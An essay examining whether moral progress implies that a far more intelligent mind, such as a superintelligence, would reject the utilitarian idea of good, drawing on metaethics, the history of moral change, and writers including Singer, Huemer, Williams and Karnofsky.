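# Does moral progress imply that any sufficiently intelligent observer would reject the human idea of utilitarian good?

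## The argument from crickets to greater minds, and the terms it uses

A cricket's concerns, if it has any, are food, mates, warmth and avoiding predators. To a person, these concerns leave out nearly everything, though they are not exactly mistaken. The intelligence-gap argument extends this comparison to a hypothetical mind as far above humans as humans are above crickets. According to the argument, such a mind would find human ethics as incomplete as we find the cricket's concerns. This would include even the most general human idea of good, the utilitarian idea that an outcome is good to the extent that it contains well-being, summed impartially over everyone who has any.

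The question belongs partly to ethics and partly to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. The argument has no known founding text or inventor. It circulates informally, often with an artificial superintelligence as the greater mind. For instance, Mindplex's *Superintelligence and ethics* (2024) casts its readers as the Humanos, a remote tribe studied by Eve, an anthropologist from one of the world's leading economies.

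### The premises

Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Moral progress has occurred, and at each stage people came to see the morality of the stage before as partial.
2. Growing intelligence or understanding drove that progress.
3. The process continues beyond the human level.
4. Some possible minds stand to us as we stand to crickets.
5. So any such mind would reject the utilitarian good.

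Moral progress is improvement in moral beliefs or practices. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), gives the example of women voting on equal terms with men in most democracies. Things can improve in this sense and still be bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, the philosopher Dale Jamieson calls it naïve to say simply that progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one. That definition works only for people who already have a fixed principle, or a stable set of virtues, to judge by. A utilitarian has such a principle, but someone who measures progress by well-being cannot then say that a mind that abandons well-being understands morality better. Someone who measures progress another way needs to explain that measure.

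The argument also shifts between two meanings of "partial", biased and incomplete. Much of what people cite as moral progress removed bias by counting women's interests alongside men's, and slaves' alongside their owners'. The utilitarian good already removes about as much of this bias as possible, since it includes the well-being of everyone who has any, including crickets if they have any. A greater mind could hardly find it biased in this way, unless it is a bias to favour beings that can fare well or badly over everything else. It would have to find the utilitarian good incomplete, and a history of shrinking bias is not much evidence for that.

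The second premise, about what drove progress, has serious defenders. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer holds that people who reason well set aside group loyalty, convention and their own desires, and so come to give everyone's interests equal consideration. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung states the general case that smarter people should be better at reasoning and learning, including about morality, and then limits it. Dung borrows the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's example that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. The example is not strong, because many of those who did not were Jewish or had Jewish families, and they needed no special insight to oppose people who were trying to destroy them.

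Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *What Is Moral Progress?*, do not count every moral improvement as progress strictly speaking, and tie progress to people's moral capacities. A kingdom that ends its wars because it has run out of money has improved, but nobody in it has become wiser. This seems a sensible way to use the word, but it makes the link between progress and better moral thinking part of the definition, so anyone who uses it this way cannot then present that link as a discovery about history.

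Singer's version causes more trouble for the intelligence-gap argument because it supports the opposite conclusion. If reason led people from concern for their tribe to the equal consideration of interests, then more reason should lead a greater mind to the utilitarian good, or keep it there. Singer accepts something close to the first two premises and concludes that utilitarianism is the truth that reason discovers. The intelligence-gap argument therefore also needs the premise that the utilitarian good is another stage of moral progress rather than its endpoint, which its proponents tend to leave out.

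The argument assumes that moral progress continues beyond the human level. Few philosophers would now defend Hegel's view that history moves in stages towards a goal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an emerging consensus that progress is merely possible, as well as open-ended, local and non-linear. The pragmatist Philip Kitcher speaks of "progress from" rather than "progress to", meaning that people fix the problems in front of them without heading for a destination. On that view, past progress has no overall direction that could be extrapolated to greater minds. People in 1950 also did not have better brains than people in 1750. They had more knowledge and different institutions, so their progress can show the effects of learning on only one kind of brain. A defender can fairly say that the process *might* continue in a greater mind, but then the conclusion is only that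 a greater mind might reject the utilitarian good. And if the process does continue, there is no obvious reason for it to stop there. A still greater mind would find that mind's verdict partial too, and for all anyone knows would return to the human one.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer examines the gap in the fourth premise using ants instead of crickets. Conitzer imagines humans who serve the ants and discover that a fungus is killing the colonies. The humans can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infectious disease, because the ants lack the concepts to understand it. Conitzer also considers the possibility that minds can't go far beyond the human level, so that people could, with effort and help, follow whatever a greater mind understood. Language and culture might let human understanding keep growing. Conitzer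 finds this somewhat plausible but sees no reason to be confident in it, and points out that after a century physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics.

Even if we grant the gap, the comparison is uneven because crickets have no theory of the good. People find a cricket's concerns narrow, but crickets make no claims that people could refute. Humans make general claims about every being that has well-being, not only themselves, and these claims, unlike appetites, can be true or false.

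### What the greater mind would be rejecting

The utilitarian good has three parts, which Chappell and co-authors define separately in *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook.

Welfarism is the view that the value of an outcome depends only on the well-being of the individuals in it. A welfarist cannot hold, for example, that a wicked person's suffering is good in itself. Critics reply that equality, beauty or the natural environment also matter apart from their effects on anyone's well-being.

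Aggregationism is the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it, so improving five lives by some amount is five times as good as improving one life by that amount. It implies that some number of mild headaches, perhaps an enormous number, outweighs a death, and some philosophers reject aggregation for this reason. Chappell and co-authors answer that most people already accept such trades, since they tolerate fatal road accidents rather than demand extremely low speed limits.

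Impartiality is the view that a given quantity of well-being is worth the same no matter whose it is, so in principle a stranger on another continent counts as much as one's own child. Some critics think that morality permits or even requires favouring family and friends. Others, called prioritarians, give extra weight to the worst off.

The utilitarian value of an outcome is *V* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ, where each *w* is one individual's well-being. In this formula, only well-being counts, it is added across individuals, and everyone's well-being has equal weight. An observer could object to any one of these features and keep the other two.

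The formula contains no instruction about what to do. Consequentialism, the claim that one ought always to promote overall value, is separate, and a mind could agree with utilitarians about what is good while denying that anyone must maximise it. The formula also leaves open whether well-being consists in pleasant experience, satisfied desire or a list of things such as knowledge and friendship. A greater mind that discovered a form of well-being no human has ever had could therefore add it to what the *w*'s measure without rejecting the formula.

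Utilitarians have also long presented their idea as the view from outside. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, wrote that one person's good is no more important than another's from "the point of view… of the universe". The intelligence-gap argument therefore uses a kind of standpoint that utilitarians already appeal to, but replaces the universe with an observer that, unlike the universe, might have opinions.

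### Realism, subjectivism and pluralism

Whether such an observer could correct us depends on what there is to be correct about.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005, revised July 2026) gives the example of Nigel, who has made a promise. To a realist, "Nigel has an obligation to keep his promise" reports a fact, much as "Nyx is a black cat" does. The entry uses "realism" more broadly, for any view on which moral claims purport to report facts and some of them are true. It treats independence from human thought as an addition that some realists make. The intelligence-gap argument depends on this addition, because if Nigel's obligation held only because people believe in it, a greater mind could not find out that people had been wrong about it.

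Subjectivism is the view that what is good depends on the attitudes of some valuer, either as they are or as they would be after ideal reflection. If a woman still cares more for her own village than for strangers after all the reflection she can manage, a subjectivist would say that the village matters more for her and that she has missed no further fact. A view can concern feelings without being subjectivist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* observes, the moral status of actions usually depends on something mental, such as the pain that follows from them. A utilitarian who holds that pain is bad even if nobody disapproves of it is a realist about the badness of pain, even though pain is mental.

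Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic goods, which cannot be reduced to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) gives happiness, liberty and friendship as the usual candidates. A pluralist may say that friendship would have value even if it didn't make friends better off, which is the monist's reason for calling it good. Pluralism is a claim about what is valuable, and it is compatible with both realism and subjectivism. It conflicts with the utilitarian good only if some basic good lies outside well-being, since well-being might itself consist of several irreducible things.

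### Four things "reject" could mean

The strongest reading is that a greater mind might judge the utilitarian good false. A realist would then say that humans had made a mistake. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Some Unattractive Meta-Ethical Positions, Free to a Good Home* (2018), compares this possibility to ancient atomism in physics, which was wrong in every detail but still a fruitful error, because people could work from it towards something better. The best of today's ethical theories may be fruitful errors too, or may not have got that far.

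The greater mind might instead judge the idea true but incomplete. Shalizi points out that a squirrel is right to prefer four nuts to three, though it could never grasp Fermat's last theorem. Humans may likewise have a dim moral sense that gets the simple cases right. Shalizi distinguishes this from a more hopeful possibility, that humans could form the missing concepts but have not yet done so, just as their ancestors once lacked the concept of zero. Either way, the greater mind would agree with humans and know more, as mathematicians agree with the squirrel and know more. This reading fits the cricket comparison best, but it is unstable because welfarism claims that *only* well-being counts. If the greater mind has found another basic good, welfarism is false, and only the weaker belief that well-being is one of the things that matter survives.

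A third kind of mind would accept the utilitarian good but give humans little weight. Suppose its own well-being, or that of beings it could create, were a million times greater than ours. That well-being would then count for more under the formula, much as utilitarians who count crickets usually count each one for less than a person. Humans might have good reason to dread such a mind, but it would still be applying the utilitarian good. If it instead discounted human well-being simply because humans are stupid, it would be putting a multiplier on the *w*'s and therefore rejecting impartiality.

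Finally, a mind might understand the utilitarian good perfectly and still not be motivated by it. Dung gives the example of a football player who wants his own team to win. If he changed that goal, he might end up playing for the other side, which would make his team less likely to win, so the goal gives him no reason to change it. Similarly, a mind that had always wanted something else could read all of moral philosophy, agree with the best of it, and keep pursuing its own goal. Whether knowing the good must motivate a mind to pursue it is a separate dispute. But this mind's indifference is not a judgment about human ethics, so it is not evidence that humans are wrong.

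So the conclusion ranges from a refutation of utilitarianism to a remark about some other creature's motives, and an argument for the weaker readings does not support the strong one. The word "any" makes the conclusion harder to defend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that for every argument there is some possible mind that does not accept it. If a transistor in one mind goes to +3 volts when that mind assents, one could build a nearly identical mind with a mechanism that flips the output to −3 volts. A claim about every mind that a trillion bits can specify has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. Yudkowsky is arguing against the hope that every sufficiently advanced mind would embrace the true morality, but his reasoning applies equally to the claim that every such mind would reject ours.

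A defender can answer that the mind with the flipped transistor is defective, and that "any" was meant to cover only minds that reason well. This is a good answer, because a mind wired to deny a proven theorem does not cast doubt on the theorem. But the answer assumes that the same standard of good ethical reasoning applies to humans and to greater minds, which a subjectivist will not accept.

"Implies" is also too strong. People have outgrown many moral views, but that is at best inductive evidence that they, or a more intelligent observer, will outgrow the utilitarian idea of good. Moral progress is a human idea too, and a far greater mind might reject it along with other human ideas.

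### The opposing view

The rival position can be set out in the same way.

1. What is good depends on the attitudes of some valuer.
2. Valuers can begin with different attitudes, and thinking harder need not bring them together.
3. So a far greater mind may care about things that humans do not, and may not care about well-being at all.
4. Apart from the valuers, there is nothing for either side to be right about.
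5. So the greater mind would differ from us without correcting us.

People who hold this view often add that there are many values. It is true that different valuers have different concerns, and the argument requires this because it depends on subjectivism. It is not enough that there are many basic goods, because a realist who is also a pluralist can say that the greater mind has noticed goods that humans missed and so is correcting the human view.

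When a reader asked whether all intelligent species would tend towards human morality, Greenberg (2011) replied that the answer depends on what one takes ethics to be about. Kant thought ethics consists of principles of practical reason, which bind every rational being, including God, angels and devils, so biology makes no difference. If ethics is instead about how creatures get along with one another, two species with different bodies, brains and mating habits could well have different ethics without either being mistaken.

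Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* describes a range of positions, from a universe in which most intelligent beings discover the same facts about what to prefer to one with no normative facts at all, not even about rationality. In one intermediate position, most intelligent beings share some moral values but also have values of their own, so a greater mind might correct us on some moral questions and simply have different values on others. In another, reflection does not settle even one person's values, because the outcome could depend on whether they drank a cup of coffee before they started.

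Under subjectivism, a greater mind could still be a useful critic, because it could show people that they are wrong about the facts or about what they themselves would want if they thought it through. Conitzer imagines a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaning, since an ant that could follow the choices would barely be an ant anymore. This is a real difficulty for anyone who defines the good by ideal reflection and extends that reflection far beyond the human level.

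The opposing view, that values depend on valuers, has to explain why the abolition of slavery was an improvement and not just a change that later people happen to like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on realism presents this problem as part of what is at stake in the debate. Subjectivists can reply that slaveholders would have condemned slavery had they reflected honestly, though this is a guess about slaveholders. Or they can borrow Kitcher's idea and say that abolition solved a problem, without claiming that it brought people closer to a moral truth. Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), goes further and argues that realism cannot account for moral progress, so the intelligence-gap argument cannot simply assume that its first premise supports realism.

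Both views imply that a far greater mind would probably not share the human idea of good, so meeting such a mind and finding that it had other values would not show which view is correct. Realists and their opponents dispute whether the difference would be a disagreement. Realists argue that two parties disagree only if each thinks the other is saying something false, and that otherwise they merely differ, like someone who likes the sea and someone who likes the mountains. Their opponents answer that people can also disagree in attitude, by wanting incompatible things, even when no fact is at issue. A human and a greater mind could certainly disagree in that way, and the greater mind would very likely get what it wanted, but this would not make its values correct.

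It might still be wise for humans to go along with the norms of greater minds. Nick Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* suggests that some norms may rest on the preferences or agreements of far greater minds, and that insisting on our own at all costs could be objectionable as well as imprudent. Such norms would bind humans roughly as a country's customs bind a visitor, who can respect them without concluding that the customs at home are mistaken. Under moral realism, humans would owe more than this kind of respect. Conitzer thinks a realist has some reason to feel comfortable in the hands of a superintelligence, because it is more likely than we are to work out what is right. He then asks what happens if the right thing turns out to be to let humanity die out gradually and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

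## The record of moral change and what can be projected from it

The first three premises of the intelligence-gap argument are claims about history: moral views have improved, growing understanding improved them, and the same process would continue in a greater mind. But people can change their moral views by changing their minds about who counts, about the facts, or about what is good in itself. The utilitarian good already includes everyone who has any well-being, so a mind that found it incomplete would have to disagree about what is good in itself. The argument therefore works only if people have revised their views on that question in the past.

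### Eight changes

Slavery had respectable defenders for most of recorded history. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer, 2016) quotes Aristotle, who classed the just acquisition of slaves as a kind of hunting or war, and the Book of Exodus, which prescribes punishment for a master whose slave dies of a beating but none if the slave gets up after a day or two. Every country has since outlawed slavery. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (Ruiz, 2026) distinguishes the width of the moral circle (the set of beings whose interests people count for their own sake) from its depth (how much weight those interests get). Abolition was largely a change of depth, since even the rule in Exodus gave a slave's life some weight. So was the change in the status of women, whose interests nearly everyone had already given some weight. Beliefs about facts also changed, including the belief that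 women were inferior, which had been one of the grounds on which men kept them from voting.

Judicial torture is harder to classify. Medieval investigators might torture a suspected witch until she confessed and named other witches, then torture the people she named to verify their guilt. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Narrowing Circle* quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that a man is not humane for ceasing to set mousetraps if he simply believes there are no mice in the house. Lewis thought that if we believed some people used the devil's powers to kill their neighbours, we would still want to execute them. The loss of belief in witches explains the end of witch trials quite well, but courts also stopped torturing people suspected of theft and murder, crimes that certainly exist, so some of the change must have been in how much a suspect's suffering counted.

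Duelling depended on a view about what is good, namely that honour is worth dying for, and few people now hold that view. In 1804 Aaron Burr, the sitting Vice President of the United States, killed the former Treasury Secretary Alexander Hamilton in a duel over some disparaging remarks. People also care less about religious and sexual purity than they once did. Sodomy and picking up sticks on the Sabbath were capital offences in medieval times. Adultery was once punishable by death too, but is now just a ground for divorce. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), in *Moral progress*, call this kind of change "demoralization", meaning that people stop treating something as a moral matter. They also give masturbation, interracial marriage and lending money at interest as examples.

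The other three cases fit a story of steady improvement less well. More people now think that animals count, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, was slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year by 2025. Families have become much smaller over two centuries. The living now do little for the gods and the dead. William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379 largely so that ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers would pray for his soul. According to Richard Dawkins, whom Branwen quotes, Wykeham now gets two prayers a year.

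| Change | What mainly changed | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition of slavery | Who counts, and how much | Beliefs about natural inferiority |
| Status of women | How much women's interests count | Beliefs about women's abilities |
| End of judicial torture and witch trials | Beliefs about the facts | How much a suspect's suffering counts |
| Attitudes to animals | Who counts, and how much | Farming practice, for the worse |
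| End of duelling | What is good: honour lost its worth | States became better at keeping the peace |
| Decline of purity offences | What is good: purity lost its worth | Beliefs about what God commands |
| Smaller families | What is good, arguably: large families lost prestige | Economic and social conditions |
| Neglect of gods and the dead | Beliefs about the facts | Who counts |

Only three of these eight cases are mainly changes in what people held to be good, though someone else might sort one or two differently, and eight famous cases are not a random sample. People gave up honour in one of the three and purity in another, both of which they had thought mattered whether or not they made anyone's life go better. These changes moved people closer to the view that only well-being matters, which is the opposite of what the intelligence-gap argument requires. To support that argument, we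 would need a case in which people who already cared about well-being discovered that something else mattered too.

Autonomy and dignity are the best candidates for values outside well-being. Ruiz counts a better understanding of consent as a form of moral progress, and Huemer thinks respect for the dignity of persons unites the great reforms. Someone who objects to a benevolent slaveholder whose slaves are content may be objecting to something other than a loss of well-being. Utilitarians reply, correctly, that people who control their own lives nearly always live better, but this doesn't obviously explain the whole objection. Some thinkers also want to extend moral concern to rivers and woods. They have not yet prevailed, but if they did, and meant it for the rivers' own sake, this would be a clear case of a value outside well-being.

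A greater mind would presumably have many moral concepts that humans lack, but these would not necessarily give it reason to reject the utilitarian idea of good. People can learn a great deal from a new concept about what is bad for someone without learning that anything besides well-being matters. Sauer and colleagues give the example of sexual harassment. Before the concept existed, women who suffered it could not easily explain to others what was wrong. But the concept largely describes a way of harming people, which a utilitarian already had reason to oppose.

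Family size is the exception because the general change in values conflicts with adding up well-being. According to Forethought, if the fertility rate in the United States had never dropped below four children per woman, the country would now have more than a billion people, most of them presumably glad to exist. A utilitarian who wants the largest total may see the absence of these extra people as an enormous loss. But very few couples can have had smaller families because they found a flaw in utilitarianism, so the change is a poor example of people outgrowing the idea.

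### Reason, truth or good conditions

Singer's account in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) gives reason the largest role. It starts from the practice of justifying oneself to others. A woman who has to defend her conduct before her whole group can't just say that it benefits her, so she needs a disinterested reason. Once she is used to giving such reasons, she may notice that her group is only one among many and that its interests are no more special than her own. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that people step onto for their own purposes and that may take them further than they intended.

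In the passage reprinted in Animal Ethics' *Peter Singer on the Expanding Circle* (2004), Singer writes that the circle can justifiably stop expanding only when it includes everyone whose welfare our actions can affect. The escalator works by exposing favouritism, and the utilitarian good has little favouritism left to expose. It therefore doesn't help someone who wants to go further, even though people at every earlier stage were surprised by how far reason went. It also doesn't show that only interests matter, so Singer needs a separate argument for that.

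Huemer instead sees moral change as heading toward liberalism in a very broad sense: the moral equality of persons, respect for the dignity of the individual, and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Over the same period, attitudes to slavery, torture, conquest and women's suffrage became more liberal in nearly every part of the world. Huemer argues that if each of these changes had a separate explanation, their shared direction would be an enormous coincidence, and that the simplest explanation is that liberalism is correct and people have gradually recognized this.

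How they notice matters for the intelligence-gap argument. On Huemer's account, culture, emotion and genes bias everyone, but some people a little less than others. These people see some of their society's errors but not all of them, because moving a short distance from one's culture is much easier than moving a long one. John Locke argued for religious toleration but refused to extend it to atheists, on the ground that promises and oaths could not bind them. Once people had accepted Locke's version, a later generation could see that it should cover atheists too. Over several centuries, a society can go from horrific values to fairly decent ones without anyone being a moral genius.

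If this is right, it is the best historical support for the second and third premises. Some people are better than others at seeing moral truths, so a far greater mind might be better still, and it might not have to proceed in short steps. Huemer expects further progress and does not claim that people now know the complete moral truth. But he defines liberalism so broadly that, by his own account, nearly every ethicist today is a liberal, including utilitarians and most of their opponents. So we can't infer from a trend towards liberalism which of them a greater mind would side with.

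Huemer also thinks that reformers tend to win because they are more rational than their opponents and have more influence, as a talented writer has more influence than a steel worker. But the people he quotes in praise of war, Friedrich Nietzsche, Henry Adams and Émile Zola, were also writers. Philosophers also disagree about whether moral truths are needed to explain the liberal trend. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the trend is easier to explain without them. Nathan Cofnas explains it by self-interest, and Arvan (2021) replies to him in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*.

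Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, give intelligence a much smaller role. They argue that humans evolved a capacity for both inclusion and exclusion, and that conditions determine which of them develops. This is their reply to people who think that evolution made humans tribal and that concern for outsiders can therefore never go very far. They compare exclusion to the armour of the water flea, which grows when the flea detects signs of predators. People who grow up among signs of threat from outsiders, such as violence, disease or competition for resources, tend to develop an exclusive morality, while people who are safe can develop an inclusive one. Beliefs count as signs too, so a demagogue who persuades people that foreigners carry disease may have the same effect as an actual epidemic.

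Buchanan and Powell think that recent progress towards justice was not inevitable and perhaps not even probable. Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, objects that an inclusive morality that depends on good conditions will fail under harsh ones, when people need it most, and suggests building institutions that work whatever people's psychology is like. Either way, people in 1950 may have been more inclusive than people in 1750 in large part because they were safer and richer. A more intelligent observer might not be safe or rich, and it might not share the human tendency to become less inclusive under threat.

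Some improvements hardly involved moral thinking. The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Huemer attributes part of this decline to changing attitudes. According to Sauer and colleagues, Buchanan and Powell attribute it largely to states becoming better at keeping the peace. If Buchanan and Powell are right, one of the largest improvements in the record is very little evidence of what any mind would conclude by thinking harder.

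### Where the circle narrowed

Huemer finds it difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberalism. Branwen suggests that this is because modern people overlook how the treatment of gods and the dead has changed. Ancient Greeks consulted oracles on matters of state and took seriously a messenger's report that the god Pan had complained about neglect. Branwen also claims that there has never been a worse time to be dead. Families used to feed their dead, keep up their graves and hold land in trust for them, whereas modern people sell the family estate when they think the market has peaked, and have ground up Egyptian mummies to make paint.

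One could reply that Pan does not exist and the dead can no longer care, so nobody has been left out. Branwen anticipates this reply and thinks the trend looks consistent only because people call a widening of the circle moral progress and a narrowing a discovery about the facts. His complaint has some merit. Defenders of slavery and male-only suffrage also relied on false beliefs about facts, so anyone who excludes the gods from the moral record as a factual matter should also exclude part of abolition and women's suffrage.

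The complaint is a weaker objection to the utilitarian good than to the history people tell about it. A utilitarian wants the moral circle to contain exactly those beings who have well-being, so removing Pan is a correction if Pan never existed. Ruiz agrees that shrinking the circle can be progress. The dead are a more interesting case because they did exist. On a theory that identifies well-being with satisfied desires, Wykeham may still have a claim on New College. If better knowledge has removed as many beings from the circle as it has added, a more intelligent and better-informed observer might also remove some that humans now include, without changing its view of what is good.

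Branwen gives other examples that look more like cycles than a trend. Some northern European countries used little torture under their own early governments, more under Rome, and little again after Rome fell. They used a great deal once centralising states revived Roman law, then eventually gave it up. China went through more cycles than that. The early Roman law of the Twelve Tables required a father to kill a badly deformed newborn, while later law forbade infanticide. The United States prides itself on having abandoned judicial torture, but it holds tens of thousands of prisoners in solitary confinement.

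Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, raises three doubts about projecting moral progress forward. It directs them at the hope that most people will eventually agree on the correct moral view and act on it, but they apply equally to the intelligence-gap argument.

Values can converge without converging on the right ones. People raised on modern values naturally see history as heading towards them, whereas a devout Christian from 1400 would see the same centuries as a long decline. Forethought offers several explanations of the liberal trend that involve no growth in wisdom. The trend may have been an accident of which countries industrialised first and which won the Second World War. Liberal values may suit industrial economies, in which case they might not outlast them. Or countries may have conformed for the sake of trade and peace, as the Mormon Church did in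 1890, when its president received a revelation against polygamy after years of pressure from the federal government. None of these explanations gives any reason to think that the trend would continue in a mind that wasn't subject to the same economic and political pressures.

People may also overestimate how much moral progress there has been. Pointing out moral regress is often taboo because it means defending a view that has gone out of fashion. Besides smaller families and factory farming, Forethought's examples of moral regress include the huge rise in incarceration and the excessive caution that has held back nuclear power and new medicines. It concedes that all of these are disputable even on utilitarian grounds. But if factory farming is as bad as it looks, it alone may make the world of 2025 worse than the world of 1900 by the utilitarian standard, at least if one simply adds up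 the suffering.

The remaining doubt concerns what drove the successes. Women and enslaved people protested, organised and argued for themselves, but chickens and people who do not exist yet cannot. Even if protest has reliably produced moral progress, it may not produce the rest of what is needed. This is a problem for the intelligence-gap argument. Perhaps a greater mind would recognise the interests of chickens without any protest, but it would then be improving by a different process, and the record of past progress would be no guide to how that process would turn out.

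Agreement so far may also be a result of how little people have reflected. Forethought compares them to walkers who start at the same spot. Whatever directions they choose, they are still close together after ten metres, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. Two groups who want to maximise well-being can both support curing malaria, even if one thinks well-being is pleasure and the other thinks it is getting what one wants. With much greater power over what lives are like, one group might aim for undifferentiated bliss, which the other might regard as a disaster.

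### Williams's induction

A more direct argument from past error to present error does not depend on any trend. Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our society is probably committing some serious, large-scale wrong without knowing it. Nearly every other society has done so, and most of the people involved seem to have been sincere. The Romans prided themselves on being civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had given up human sacrifice. They were right that this was progress, but they also kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks it would be naïve to assume that ours is the first generation to have got everything right, especially when our parents' generation so clearly had not.

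Williams's second argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. If there are fifteen independent moral questions, and we are 95 per cent confident of avoiding a catastrophic mistake on each, the chance of avoiding one on all fifteen is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent. So it is more likely than not that we are catastrophically wrong about something, even though we have good reason to be confident about each question taken alone. Williams considers these figures conservative, because there are more than fifteen such questions and some deserve less confidence. On some questions we could also err in either direction, for example by punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently.

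This is a good argument, at least for moral realists, to whom Williams addresses it. But its conclusion is that we are wrong somewhere, and the intelligence-gap argument works only if we are wrong about well-being in particular. Suppose one of the fifteen claims were that only well-being is good. If we learned for certain that at least one of the fifteen was mistaken, the probability that this one was mistaken would rise from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent (0.05 divided by 0.54). That is worth taking seriously, but it does not come close to showing that any sufficiently intelligent mind would reject the idea.

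A utilitarian could recognise most of the mistakes Williams lists, because they are roughly errors in calculating well-being. We may be wrong about who has moral standing, what harms children, how many people to imprison or how much to do for the world's poor. If pigs are a hundredth as conscious as people, and the wrong of killing is proportional to consciousness, then slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year in the United States is comparable to killing a million people. The exception is Williams's suggestion that breaking a promise might be about as serious as doing harm. In that case, it would be a moral catastrophe that more than eight hundred thousand American couples divorce each year after promising to stay together until death. This would be the kind of error the intelligence-gap argument depends on, though most readers will find other items on the list more worrying.

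A defender could apply the induction to theories of the good instead of to societies. People who lived for honour, purity or the glory of God were as sure of themselves as utilitarians are, and most of their descendants think they were wrong. The defender could see no reason for utilitarianism to be an exception. This version is better because it concerns theories of the good, which are what the question is about. But it rests on few examples, and those theories mostly lost ground to concern for how people's lives go, a concern utilitarianism shares. No society has ever been thoroughly utilitarian and then rejected the theory, so there is no record of it failing as the others did. Philosophers have disputed utilitarianism for as long as it has existed, but they did not need a greater intelligence to do so.

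### Karnofsky's opposite projection

Some people look at the same history and predict that utilitarianism will prevail. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wants an ethics that will still look good after much more moral progress. In *Future-proof ethics*, he argues that common sense has a horrible track record, since it has endorsed wife-beating, slavery and lynching, and that people who rely on it today risk endorsing similar wrongs.

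Karnofsky's alternative has three parts. People should derive their moral views from a few principles they have examined closely, rather than judge each case by intuition. They should weigh all benefits and harms on one consistent scale, so that saving a child from drowning is worth some definite number of educations. And they should count every being that can feel pleasure or suffering, whether person, farm animal or software. Karnofsky bases the single scale on a result by the economist John Harsanyi, which Karnofsky takes to show that anyone who wants an ethics based entirely on the needs and wants of others is pushed towards some form of utilitarianism.

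The evidence that utilitarianism can anticipate moral change comes largely from its founder, Jeremy Bentham (1747–1832). He called for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women, the right to divorce, the decriminalisation of homosexual acts and legal protection for animals, mostly long before these views were common. The argument is that utilitarianism, having anticipated so many later views, may also anticipate views that are not yet common today.

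The list is impressive, but it is subject to selection bias, because people disproportionately remember the utilitarians whose causes won. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge, was also a utilitarian, and he wrote *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* to attack John Stuart Mill's case for liberty and women's rights. A fair test would count all utilitarians and all their predictions, including the embarrassing ones, rather than Bentham's record alone.

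The method could also lead to systems other than utilitarianism. Roman Catholic moral teaching, for example, also derives uncomfortable conclusions from a few principles and holds to them when fashions change. A Catholic could start from the needs of God, where Karnofsky starts from the needs of others, and would then predict a very different future. Preferring Karnofsky's starting point requires already thinking it is better. Karnofsky uses present values to identify past errors and then recommends the theory that would have avoided them, so the theory's agreement with present values is unsurprising. Even if later generations did endorse utilitarianism, this would show that it was right only if later generations are generally wiser, which is the point in dispute.

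Branwen asks why people who can forecast which way morality will move have not already moved that way. Someone who knows that a coin will come up tails does not keep guessing heads. One answer is that most people are slow, biased or committed to their old views, and that a careful person can get ahead of them. This may well be true, and it is roughly what Huemer thinks reformers do. But the forecast then depends on the forecaster's own moral judgement rather than on the trend.

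Karnofsky endorses the system with reservations, keeping some non-utilitarian rules, such as not deceiving people and keeping one's word. Karnofsky applies utilitarianism only where it does not conflict with these rules, for example in deciding where to give money. Someone can follow such rules and still accept the utilitarian good, which ranks outcomes and does not tell anyone to lie. But Karnofsky's reservations suggest that even a sympathetic forecaster would not want to rely entirely on the forecast.

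Karnofsky extends the direction of past moral change, towards counting more beings more equally, and reaches utilitarianism with concern for all sentient life. The intelligence-gap argument starts only from the fact that people keep changing their minds, and the inference is that they, or something greater, will change the utilitarian view of good as well. Karnofsky's projection specifies a direction, so it can turn out to be wrong. Predicting that some mind will eventually reject some idea, for reasons nobody can state, is much safer but much less informative.

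### By what standard was it progress?

The intelligence-gap argument has an internal problem that more historical evidence would not fix. Calling abolition progress requires a standard, presumably that the suffering and freedom of the enslaved mattered and that slaveholders were wrong to discount them. Suppose that a greater mind rejects this standard along with every other human one, and that we ought to accept its verdict. Then we no longer have any reason to call abolition progress, which leaves us with no past progress to project and so no reason to expect the greater mind to be right. If we keep the standard, we have a reason to think that a mind that rejects it is mistaken.

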